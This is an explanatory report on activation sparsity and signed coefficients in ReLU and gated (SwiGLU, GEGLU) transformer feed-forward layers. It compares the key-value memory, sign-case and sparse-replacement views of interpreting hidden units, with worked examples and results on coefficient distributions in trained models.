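# Activation sparsity and signed activations in gated feed-forward layers

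## How ReLU and gated feed-forward layers compute their output

Activation sparsity means that most of a neural network's hidden units output zero for any given input. In language models, the term mainly concerns the feed-forward layers of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current systems. Early transformers used an activation function called ReLU in these layers, which outputs zero for every negative input. Researchers came to interpret such layers as a kind of memory in which a few stored entries match the current text and the layer adds up their contents. Most current models instead use gated layers, most commonly SwiGLU, whose units almost never output exactly zero and can output negative as well as positive numbers. Whether the memory interpretation still holds for gated layers depends on two separate properties, sparsity and sign, both of which follow from how a single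 layer computes its output.

### The residual stream and the hidden unit

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. Self-attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies a position's vector by an output matrix to score every possible next token.

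Write $r$ for the residual stream just before a feed-forward layer. The layer takes a rescaled copy, $x = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(r)$, and the stream afterwards is $r + \mathrm{FF}(x)$. In the original design the layer multiplies $x$ by one matrix, applies ReLU to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by another matrix. The inner vector between the two matrices is wider than the stream, often four times as wide. Each of its coordinates is a hidden unit (many papers call it a neuron), with its own input weights $k_i$ and one output vector $v_i$. Leaving out constant terms, the whole layer is then a sum over units:

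$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x) = \max(0,\; k_i \cdot x)$$

The number $m_i$ is the unit's coefficient and $v_i$ is its value vector. The layer's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. This is matrix multiplication written out unit by unit, so it holds for any function that produces the coefficients. Assigning meanings to $k_i$, $m_i$ and $v_i$ is a separate step of interpretation.

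### The key-value reading

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets a feed-forward layer as a memory. These layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but most research had focused on attention. On this reading, the input weights $k_i$ are a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, the coefficient is the strength of the match, and the value vector is what the layer retrieves, in the best case a distribution over the tokens likely to come next. The formal resemblance to a key-value memory was already known, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits it to the original Transformer paper of 2017. Geva and colleagues then examined what the keys and values contain.

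"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer ReLU model that Baevski and Auli had trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 hidden units per layer. Ten units were drawn at random from each layer, and each unit's coefficient was computed for every sentence prefix in the training data. Graduate students then searched each unit's 25 highest-coefficient prefixes for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every unit, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes. One unit in the first layer had its highest coefficients on text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer had its highest on text about television shows.

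The evidence for interpreting the values is weaker than for the keys. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives a ranking of next tokens, and Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token was the one that followed the unit's strongest training example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5% of units, far above chance (0.0004%). The test of the keys is also limited because it covers only the top of each unit's range, so it doesn't show what a middling coefficient means. The units also act in combination. A typical token gave 10–50% of a layer's units a nonzero coefficient, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every unit in it.

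Two properties of ReLU make it natural to read the layer as a memory lookup. First, most coefficients are zero, and a unit with a zero coefficient adds nothing to the output, so one can list the entries that the layer retrieved for a token and ignore the rest. Second, no coefficient is negative, so each coefficient can serve as a degree of match, with zero meaning no match, and a given value vector always pushes the residual stream in the same direction.

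The memory analogy depends more on coefficients not being negative than on some being exactly zero. Geva and colleagues based it on the "neural memory" that Sukhbaatar and colleagues described in 2015, which computes its coefficients with softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers summing to one. Softmax never yields an exact zero, so this kind of memory works without exact sparsity, but it cannot have negative coefficients. The token rankings also depend on the sign. Geva and colleagues remark that the coefficient does not change the ranking that a value vector induces, which is true as long as the coefficient is positive. A negative coefficient reverses the ranking, so the token the unit promoted most becomes the one it suppresses most.

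### How sparse ReLU layers are

A freshly initialized ReLU layer has about half its coefficients at zero, because a random dot product is as often negative as positive. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) found that the layers became much sparser during training, even though nothing in the training objective rewarded sparsity. In T5-Base, a text model from Google, the nonzero share had fallen to an average of 2.7% across layers by the end of training, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. Their summary figures are 3.0% nonzero for T5-Base and 6.3% for ViT-B/16, an image classifier. ViT normally uses GELU, a smooth function, but they switched it to ReLU so that they could count zeros, and lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

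In T5's first layer, 93.5% of units were nonzero on fewer than a tenth of tokens, and every unit was nonzero at least occasionally, so the low average did not hide a small group of units that are always on. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found a different pattern in a six-layer model with 32,768 units per layer. Between 2.6% and 7.1% of units were nonzero per token, depending on the layer, but in the first layer only 13.3% of units had a nonzero coefficient anywhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Most of the zeros in that layer come from units that have fallen out of use rather than from selective matching.

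Another reason not to treat sparsity alone as evidence for the memory reading is that it doesn't show whether the few entries a layer adds per token mean anything. Li and colleagues retrained the image classifier on random labels and, separately, on images of random pixels. Every layer still ended with under 10% of its coefficients nonzero. In another run, they drew fresh random images and labels throughout training, so there was nothing to learn. Some middle layers became denser, with roughly 10–20% of their coefficients nonzero, but this was still far below the initial half. Li and colleagues suspect that training dynamics cause the sparsity. They prove that, while the output weights are still random, the gradient on any positive activation is positive in expectation, so early training steps tend to shrink activations whatever the data.

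Some models newer than T5 and ViT use squared ReLU, $\max(0, z)^2$, which has the same zeros as ReLU. One is Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model that combines attention and feed-forward blocks with Mamba blocks, an alternative to attention. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran it on about a million tokens and counted exact zeros, with no threshold. On average, 92.7% of coefficients were zero, and the individual layers they list range from 86.5% to 97.2%. The average may be slightly high because they counted after squaring, and the square of a very small number can round to zero. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) similarly reports more than 90% zeros in squared-ReLU layers. Each feed-forward layer in Nemotron-H has 21,504 units, so the remaining 7.3% still amounts to about 1,570 value vectors per token.

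### Smooth functions and gates

Most developers have moved away from ReLU. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) puts the move down to more stable optimization and better performance with smooth functions. The two common ones are

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

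where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Many papers refer to SiLU as Swish. Strictly, Swish is the family $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, and SiLU is its member with $\beta = 1$.

SiLU and GELU both multiply $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $z$. The result is close to $z$ for large positive $z$, close to zero for large negative $z$, and dips below zero for moderate negative $z$. Setting SiLU's derivative to zero gives $z = -(1 + e^{z})$, whose solution, $z \approx -1.278$, gives a minimum of about $-0.278$. GELU has a shallower minimum of about $-0.17$ near $z = -0.75$.

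Gating is a separate change. Dauphin and colleagues had introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) for convolutional networks: two linear maps of the same input, one of them passed through a sigmoid, multiplied coordinate by coordinate. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put this product into the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. A hidden unit in such a layer has two sets of input weights, which yield two numbers:

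- the gate score, $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$, which goes through the activation function;
- the linear score, $l = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, which does not.

The coefficient is the activated gate score times the linear score, which is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) \cdot l$ in SwiGLU and $\mathrm{GELU}(g) \cdot l$ in GEGLU. As before, the layer multiplies each value vector by its coefficient and sums the results. Papers and code often call the three weight matrices gate, up and down, as *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) does. The up matrix holds the weights for the linear score, and the down matrix holds the value vectors.

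| Type of unit | Coefficient | Exactly zero over a whole range of scores? | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, g)$ | yes | no |
| GELU | $g\,\Phi(g)$ | no | yes, down to about −0.17 |
| SiLU | $g\,\sigma(g)$ | no | yes, down to about −0.28 |
| GLU | $\sigma(g) \cdot l$ | no | yes, without limit |
| ReGLU | $\max(0, g) \cdot l$ | yes | yes, without limit |
| GEGLU | $\mathrm{GELU}(g) \cdot l$ | no | yes, without limit |
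| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) \cdot l$ | no | yes, without limit |

ReLU suited the interpretation of feed-forward layers as memories because its coefficients can be exactly zero and are never negative. Gated layers with a smooth activation function lose these two properties for different reasons. The smooth function removes the exact zeros, and the large negative coefficients come from the linear score, which can take either sign. ReGLU therefore also has large negative coefficients, even though its gate is a ReLU.

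Developers adopted gated layers because they predict text better with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. Shazeer tested them in T5-Base. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so he kept the totals equal by cutting the hidden units per layer from 3,072 to 2,048. On held-out text, the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. Without a gate, GELU and SiLU scored 1.679 and 1.683, no better than ReLU. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found the same pattern in a larger survey. The final loss was 1.865 for the standard transformer, 1.863 and 1.865 for ungated GELU and SiLU, and 1.806 for SwiGLU. ReGLU, which still produces exact zeros because its gate uses ReLU, scored 1.832 in the survey and 1.645 in Shazeer's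 test. The multiplication therefore accounts for more than half of the gain, and the smooth function helps only in combination with it.

It is less clear why the multiplication helps. Shazeer offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) argues from approximation theory that a plain ReLU unit is piecewise linear in its input while a gated one is piecewise quadratic, so with gating the approximation error falls with the cube of the number of parameters instead of the square. The argument uses a ReLU gate, which still outputs exact zeros, so it does not depend on losing them. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) instead looks for the cause in how gating changes the conditioning of the training problem. Several model families adopted gated layers before these explanations were published. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated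 Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list Llama and OLMo among those with SwiGLU, and Gemma with GEGLU.

### Four units worked by hand

In SwiGLU, a unit's gate score and linear score can each be positive or negative, which gives four sign cases. The examples here use one unit for each case, with gate scores of 2 and −1. For a gate score of 2, $\sigma(2) = 1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.881$, so $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) \approx 1.762$. For a gate score of −1, $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.269$, so $\mathrm{SiLU}(-1) \approx -0.269$. Multiplying each unit's SiLU value by its linear score gives its coefficient.

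| Gate score | Linear score | SiLU(gate score) | Coefficient | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.762 | 5.28 | adds the value vector |
| 2 | −3 | 1.762 | −5.28 | subtracts it |
| −1 | 4 | −0.269 | −1.08 | subtracts it |
| −1 | −4 | −0.269 | 1.08 | adds it |

None of the four coefficients is zero, and two are negative. With ReLU in the gate only the last two would vanish.

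SiLU keeps the sign of its input, so a coefficient is positive when the two scores have the same sign and negative when they differ. A positive coefficient can come from two positive scores or two negative ones, so the coefficient alone is not enough to determine the sign of the gate score. When the gate score is positive, the factor multiplying the linear score has no upper limit, but when the gate score is negative, the size of that factor never exceeds about 0.278. The units with a gate score of −1 are already close to that limit.

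The sign of a coefficient also depends on a convention. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, flipping the signs of both the linear-score weights and the value vector leaves a unit's behaviour unchanged, because the coefficient also changes sign and its product with the value vector stays the same. Such a flip would turn the second unit's −5.28 into 5.28. It cannot make all of a unit's coefficients positive, because the same unit's linear score may be 3 on one token and −3 on the next.

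### Why exact zeros all but disappear

The factor $\sigma(g)$ is positive for every finite $g$, so a SwiGLU coefficient, $g\,\sigma(g)\,l$, is zero only if $g = 0$ or $l = 0$. Each condition has the form $w \cdot x = 0$, which for nonzero $w$ defines a hyperplane in the input space. Even thousands of these hyperplanes, from thousands of units, have zero total volume, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on any of them. In contrast, a ReLU coefficient is zero wherever $k \cdot x \le 0$, which is half of the input space.

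*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves the general property behind this. Gated layers with SiLU or GELU are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume. The theorem does not apply to ReLU because ReLU has a kink at zero.

A model processes only a countable number of texts, so its actual inputs are not continuous. But the same reasoning applies to the weights. For any fixed nonzero input, almost no choice of weights makes a score exactly zero. The remaining source of zeros is rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, SiLU rounds to zero only for gate scores around −90 or lower. GELU approaches zero much faster as scores become more negative, so it rounds to zero at less negative scores.

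With SiLU, a coefficient can be close to zero without being exactly zero. At a gate score of −10, SiLU is about −0.00045, so a linear score of 4 gives a coefficient of about −0.002. The count that gives 92.7% zeros for Nemotron-H includes only exact zeros, so it would treat this unit as active. A model's functional sparsity is how many of these near-zero coefficients can be removed with a small, stated loss in performance. It has to be measured on trained models.

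## Three ways to read a gated hidden unit

A SwiGLU unit almost always contributes to the layer's sum, and it can subtract its value vector as well as add it. Researchers who want to interpret such units have responded in three ways. Some keep the key-value reading but let a coefficient be any real number and count only the large ones (the memory view). Others argue that a unit with two sets of input weights behaves differently depending on the signs of the two values they produce, so "a key matched" is too coarse a description (the sign-case view). Others doubt that the units of an ordinary dense layer are worth reading, and would instead study a layer trained to be sparse or a sparse network trained to stand in for the original (the replacement view). The names of the three views are this report's own.

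### The memory view

A gated layer's output is still a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient. On the memory view, the coefficient's absolute value is how much of an entry the layer uses, and its sign determines whether the layer adds or subtracts that entry. Subtraction can be a useful kind of retrieval because it lets the layer suppress a group of words without a second entry.

The absence of zero coefficients also doesn't rule out the memory view in principle, since the softmax memory on which Geva and colleagues based it has none either. The view does require a few coefficients to be so much larger than the rest that they account for most of the output. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) describes the two extremes. In the ideal case, only one coefficient is nonzero and a single value vector makes up the whole output. In the worst case, all coefficients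 are equal and the output is an average of everything stored. According to the paper, outlying coefficients dominate in practice.

Small coefficients can still add up to a large contribution because there are so many of them. Suppose 10,000 units have coefficients of 0.01 and value vectors of length 1. If the value vectors point in unrelated directions, their weighted sum has a length of about 1, and if they all point the same way it has a length of 100. Value vectors also differ in length, so a modest coefficient on a long vector can matter more than a large one on a short vector. For this reason, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) includes a variant that multiplies each coefficient by the length of its value vector before comparing units.

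### How MemoryLLM works

Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple built a model to fit the memory view. They criticize earlier work more over the layer's input than over the gate. In an ordinary transformer, a feed-forward layer reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. This input is a mixture that changes with context, so nobody can say in advance what it represents. Geva and colleagues therefore had to use examples to infer what a key matched.

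MemoryLLM removes the mixture. Every transformer starts by looking up a fixed vector, the embedding, for each token. In MemoryLLM every feed-forward layer, however deep, reads this embedding $x_0$ instead of the residual stream. Attention still reads the residual stream $r$, and the two run side by side:

$$r_{L+1} = r_L + \mathrm{Attn}_L(r_L) + \mathrm{FF}_L(\mathrm{LayerNorm}_L(x_0))$$

Each feed-forward layer has its own layer norm, which Jaiswal and colleagues found helped training considerably. They trained such models from scratch, with 250 million to 1 billion parameters.

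The input to a feed-forward layer now depends only on the token at that position. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each layer has only that many possible inputs, and one can compute every coefficient for all of them without sampling any text. This also saves memory on the graphics card, because an operator can compute each layer's output for each token once, store the results as a table on disk, and fetch rows as needed.

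But the feed-forward layers in this design can't respond to context. They retrieve the same entries for "bank" after "river" as after "savings", so attention alone has to distinguish the two meanings. The design performed worse than a conventional model with the same total number of parameters, so Jaiswal and colleagues added a compromise, Flex-MemoryLLM. A standard block in their experiments has about $8h^2$ feed-forward parameters, where $h$ is the width of the residual stream. Flex-MemoryLLM moves $h^2$, $2h^2$ or $3h^2$ of these into a linear module that reads the residual stream, and leaves the rest as context-free memory.

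Inside the memory, the up weights are the keys and the value vectors are the values. The learned gate amplifies or suppresses each key's match with the query. The computation is still ordinary SwiGLU. A finite list of queries makes it much easier to tell what a key responds to, but it does not create exact zeros or prevent negative coefficients.

### Which weights are the key?

Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, also treat the up weights as keys, or addresses, and describe the gate weights as "a second set of keys" that modulate how much each memory slot contributes. STEM therefore replaces the up matrix in each layer with a table that has one row per token in the vocabulary. Each row contains one number for each hidden unit, which replaces that unit's linear score. STEM still computes the gate from the residual stream because, they argue, the address can be specific to a token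 but the gate needs the context to adapt the retrieval. Since each row belongs to one token, an experimenter can also swap the row for "Spain" with the row for "Germany", without changing the text, and see whether the model retrieves different facts.

They make their argument using a sigmoid gate, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Such a gate can only weaken a match, so "modulate" describes it accurately. The word fits SwiGLU less well because SiLU has no upper limit, so the gate can contribute as much to a coefficient's size as the supposed key does. The gate also reverses the coefficient's sign when the gate score is negative.

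Ye and colleagues reverse these roles, putting the key matrix inside the Swish function and calling the matrix that produces the linear score the gating matrix. This choice has little effect on their work, because they treat the whole product as the key's activation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, also use the whole product, but give neither factor a role of its own. To detect which answer to a multiple-choice question is true, they record every unit's coefficient at the last token for each candidate answer. They then look for units whose coefficient tends to be highest for the correct answer and others whose coefficient tends to be lowest, and use both kinds as predictors. The method uses only the order of the coefficients, so it does not treat zero as "no match".

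There is a good reason to use the whole product, because it is the number that multiplies the value vector, and the two factors can trade places without changing it. The four units from the earlier hand calculation show what depends on the choice:

| Gate score | Linear score | If the up weights are the key | If the gate weights are the key | Whole product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | match of 3, weighted by 1.76 | match of 1.76, multiplied by 3 | 5.28 |
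| 2 | −3 | opposite of a match (−3), weighted by 1.76 | match of 1.76, multiplied by −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 4 | match of 4, weighted by −0.27 | no match (−0.27), multiplied by 4 | −1.08 |
| −1 | −4 | opposite of a match (−4), weighted by −0.27 | no match (−0.27), multiplied by −4 | 1.08 |

In the third row, the key matched strongly if we treat the up weights as the key, but did not match if we treat the gate weights as the key. We can't tell from the arithmetic which description is right. Reading the whole product instead avoids the contradiction but hides the sign of the gate score.

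### The sign-case view

Gerstner and Schütze describe a gated unit as comparing its input with two directions rather than a single key. The gate weights give one direction, the linear-score weights give the other, and the unit's effect depends on both comparisons. Suppose a unit's gate weights point along a direction that means "a verb comes next", while its linear-score weights and its value vector both point along the direction for the word "review". If the input indicates that a verb comes next, the unit strengthens whatever component the residual stream already has along the "review" direction, whether positive or negative. If the input weakly indicates something other than a verb, the gate score is slightly negative and the effect reverses, so the unit subtracts "review" when the residual stream already leans towards it.

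A memory entry labelled "review" describes only one of these four behaviours. The description has to include the signs of both scores, because the unit is strongly active both when it promotes the word and when it suppresses it. Gerstner and Schütze also object to the common assumption that Swish and GELU are in effect ReLU, because it presupposes that cases with a negative gate score don't matter.

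The sign-case view also gives a reason for having two directions. Two perpendicular vectors can both resemble a third. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with $(1,1)$. A unit can therefore use its two sets of input weights as separate tests for one concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. They argue that if both sets equal $(1,0)$, the unit activates positively wherever the first coordinate is positive. If the gate weights are $(1,0)$ and the linear-score weights are $(0,1)$, it does so only where both coordinates are positive, so it detects the concept more precisely.

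Strictly, this description fits only a ReLU gate. With SiLU, the coefficient is also positive when both scores are negative, although the gate factor there stays small. The second test narrows the region of strong positive coefficients, but it also creates strong negative coefficients when only the linear score is negative. A defender of the memory view can treat the two tests together as a stricter kind of key, but the negative coefficients are harder to explain.

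One way to fit it in is to split the unit in two. For any linear score $l$,

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\, l\, v = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\max(0, l)\, v \;+\; \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\max(0, -l)\,(-v)$$

When the gate score is positive, both coefficients on the right are nonnegative and at least one is zero. A signed unit is then equivalent to two entries of the old kind that share a gate and have opposite contents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses notation that fits this idea. It puts a plus or minus sign after each unit's number, as in "L5/N8659+", and gives a description for each pairing of unit and sign.

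However, the two entries are not independent. Their contents are always exact opposites, so training can't change one without changing the other, and their linear-score weights are opposites too. Perhaps only one of them is useful and the other is a by-product. Handling negative gate scores would require splitting each unit into four entries, which would make the memory view the same as the sign-case view in different notation. The remaining dispute is whether the extra cases are frequent and strong enough to need their own descriptions.

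### The replacement view

On the replacement view, unlike the previous two, the hidden unit is not the right thing to interpret. Arora and colleagues argue against this view. They trace it to Smolensky's point in 1986 that the concepts a network uses need not line up with its individual units, and they describe it as the general belief in the field.

The case for it is geometric. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts occur at a time, a model can give each its own direction and represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called superposition, and Elhage and colleagues set out the argument in 2022. A concept then corresponds to a pattern across several units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of several unrelated concepts. Even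 a layer with only ten nonzero coefficients could be unreadable if each of those ten units had five meanings. On this view, restoring sparsity or keeping track of signs would not address the main problem. Gerstner and Schütze attribute a middle position to Gurnee and colleagues, in which a readable feature is a combination of a few units, and sometimes just one.

One remedy is to train a second network to find the concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector $a$ of the model's activations, often the feed-forward layer's output, and rewrites it in terms of a large dictionary:

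$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training favors a reconstruction $\hat{a}$ close to $a$ and penalizes nonzero features in $f$, so only a few features are active, each with its own direction. A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It learns to predict the feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it imitates the layer's computation instead of describing the result. With a ReLU, both methods restore the sparse, nonnegative activations that made ReLU layers look like memories, but in a network that the interpreter has trained.

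Another remedy is to make the model's own layer sparse from the start. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces the feed-forward layer with a large pool of units that have no activation function, and adds a gating network to choose among them. The gating network compresses the input to 128 numbers and computes two short lists of scores from them. Each unit corresponds to a pair, one score from each list, so the cost of choosing grows only with the square root of the number of units. The eight highest-scoring units receive gating weights $s_i$, and all others receive exactly zero:

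$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i:\, s_i \neq 0} s_i\, (w_{\text{in},i} \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The full layer adds up several such channels. Once the gating weights are set, each channel is a matrix of rank at most eight, and the weights fully specify that matrix. An interpreter can therefore compare how the layer processes two tokens by comparing their gating weights, without training a second network. Schug's layer restores exact sparsity but not a fixed sign, because $w_{\text{in},i} \cdot x$ can be negative, so the interpreter still has to decide what a subtracted value vector means.

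The two remedies have different drawbacks. A layer designed to be sparse is readable only in models trained with it, and the same limit applies to MemoryLLM and STEM. SAEs and transcoders work on existing models but only approximate them. Arora and colleagues note that the dictionary fails to reconstruct part of the activations and that one concept tends to split into several features. Ye and colleagues add that a trained substitute may introduce features the original layer never had. The original layer already contains a decomposition into value vectors, and by Occam's razor one should test that decomposition before training another.

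Arora and colleagues also give a geometric argument for reading the units. The activation function and the multiplication by the linear score act on each coordinate separately. Rotating the inner vector before these steps would change what the layer computes, so the architecture makes these coordinates special, and training is more likely to align concepts with them. The layer's output has no such special coordinates. The argument makes it more plausible that units have readable meanings, but it doesn't rule out superposition, because one coordinate can still represent several concepts.

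### Methods that aim at speed

Much of the evidence on small coefficients comes from papers on sparsification, most of which aim to make models run faster and take no side in this dispute over interpretation. If a coefficient is zero, the hardware doesn't need to load that unit's value vector, and if a program can predict the zero in advance, it can skip the input weights too. *Prox* (2026), which describes a method for making feed-forward layers sparse without retraining, uses neutral names for the three quantities: the up-branch activation, the gated nonlinear activation, and their product, the intermediate SwiGLU state.

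Names in this literature can mislead readers from interpretability. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) calls the linear branch the "value" stream, but in the key-value reading, the values are the output weights, and the linear branch is on the input side. The paper aims to halve the memory reads for the two input matrices by deriving both from one shared matrix, and its use of "value" is not a claim that the branch stores anything.

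### The questions that divide the views

The memory view depends on a few coefficients being much larger than the rest on a typical token. If the distribution is broad, a list of the largest entries leaves out much of what the layer does, whatever the entries mean.

A direct test of whether the small coefficients can be dropped is to set them to zero and measure how much the loss increases. Concentration alone is not enough evidence, because thousands of small terms can add up. A small increase would support the memory view, which holds that only the large coefficients matter. It would also somewhat weaken the sign-case view if the removed coefficients included nearly all of those with a negative gate score. Either result would be compatible with the replacement view, because superposition concerns what the remaining units mean.

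Developers can convert a layer by replacing SiLU with ReLU and training the model further until it performs well again. The gate then produces exact zeros, but the linear score can still make coefficients negative. The zeros may reveal structure that was already in the original layer if the weights barely change. But if training reorganizes the units, the converted layer is a new object, and we learn as little about the original from reading it as we would from reading an unfaithful transcoder.

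On the memory view, a negative coefficient subtracts the same content that a positive one adds. The sign-case view instead predicts that a unit responds to different contexts and serves different purposes depending on its two signs, and that weakly negative gate scores sometimes matter. If one sign of each unit turned out to be noise, the older description of a key and its match would need little change.

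A layer might pass every test of sparsity and still consist of units with many unrelated meanings, as it would if the replacement view is right. To find out whether people can read the strongly active units, one has to compare them with the features of a trained substitute, on the same model and by the same measures.

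## How activations are distributed in trained gated models

The memory view holds only if a few coefficients on a typical token are much larger than all the others. Researchers have plotted the coefficients of trained models running on ordinary text, most of them to find computation they could skip. They largely agree that the coefficients of gated layers cluster around zero and have long tails. Their estimates of how many coefficients a layer can lose vary much more.

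### The shape of the coefficients

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B, a SwiGLU model from Meta, on web text and plotted its activations at blocks 8, 16 and 24. The plots motivated TEAL, their method for setting small activations to zero. The input to each feed-forward layer roughly followed a Gaussian bell curve. The coefficients also had a single peak at zero, but the peak was sharper and the tails were longer. Their shape was closer to a Laplace distribution, whose density is

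$$f(s) = \frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|s|/b},$$

where $b$ sets the width. A Gaussian has $s^2$ in the exponent instead of $|s|$, so large values become rare much faster. Both curves are symmetric, so positive and negative coefficients are about equally common.

Newer models show the same shape. *Prox* fitted both curves to the coefficients in layer 8 of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, and found them sharply peaked and Laplace-like. The paper also works out how concentrated such a layer would be. If one keeps the largest fraction $f$ of the coefficients, their share of the total squared size is

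$$q(f) = \frac{f}{2}\,(a^2 + 2a + 2), \qquad a = -\ln f.$$

For $f = 0.3$ this gives 87.9%. A Gaussian layer would give about 78%, so the Laplace shape is moderately more concentrated. The same formula gives 60% for the top tenth of the coefficients and only 2.4% for the ten largest in a layer of 14,336 units, as in Llama-3-8B. A layer that retrieved only ten entries would have a far more concentrated distribution.

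Histograms like these also pool many units and tokens. If each unit's coefficients followed a Gaussian, but some units had much wider Gaussians than others, the pooled histogram would still have a sharp peak and long tails. (A Laplace distribution is itself a mixture of Gaussians of different widths.) The pooled shape is therefore weak evidence that individual units behave as selective keys should, with small coefficients on most tokens and large ones on a few.

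The distributions in different layers differ mostly in scale. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) measured LLaMA-2 7B, an older SwiGLU model, on a mixed collection of texts. They recorded the length of each unit's whole contribution, $\lVert m_i v_i \rVert$, which depends on the length of the value vector as well as the coefficient. After they rescaled each layer by its maximum, the distributions looked much alike, with many small contributions and a few large ones. The average length grew with depth, so a single cut-off for the whole model would remove many more units from the early layers than from the late ones.

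How far the tails extend depends partly on the activation function. *PowLU* (2026) tracked the spread of values in a 7.9-billion-parameter model during low-precision training. With SwiGLU, the maximum values were much higher than with the paper's own activation function, and the gradients had severe outliers, which can make training unstable.

### The two scores behind each coefficient

The TEAL histograms cover the layer's input and its coefficients but not the two scores in between, though some properties of those scores follow from the arithmetic. Each score is a weighted sum of thousands of input coordinates, and sums of many weakly related terms tend towards a bell curve. A given unit's curve need not be centred on zero, because its average score over many tokens is the dot product of its weights with the average input, which can be positive or negative.

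The gate activation, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$, is lopsided even if the gate score $g$ is symmetric, because SiLU never falls below about −0.278, so all the large values are positive. The coefficients can still be symmetric, because each one is the product of the gate activation and the linear score, which can take either sign. If the linear score is as likely to be positive as negative at every value of the gate score, then so is the coefficient.

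*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) observes that SiLU barely changes a large positive gate score, so in the tails the coefficient is close to the product $g \cdot l$. Large positive coefficients then occur when the input points along the sum of the unit's gate and linear-score weights, and large negative ones when it points along their difference. The paper also finds that the two weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the two scores would then be nearly uncorrelated.

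Trained SwiGLU models depend on their large positive gate activations. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) altered these activations in trained models during evaluation only. Capping them did the least harm, shrinking them smoothly did more, and removing them did the most. In the same paper, models trained from scratch with MemGLU, a gate that closes the long positive tail, performed nearly as well as SwiGLU models at both sizes tested. A language model can therefore do without the tail if it is trained without it from the start.

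### Why the product piles up near zero

A product is close to zero if either factor is, so small products are common. When both factors are fairly large, their product is even larger, so two scores of 3 give 9. A product of two centred scores therefore has a sharper peak and longer tails than either score alone.

The product $z$ of two independent standard normal numbers has density $K_0(|z|)/\pi$, where $K_0$ is a Bessel function that grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero and falls slightly faster than $e^{-|z|}$ in the tails. The product has the same variance as a single standard normal number, but it lies within 0.1 of zero about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for the single number. It lies beyond 3 in either direction about 2% of the time, compared with 0.27%. SiLU puts more values near zero by shrinking every negative gate score.

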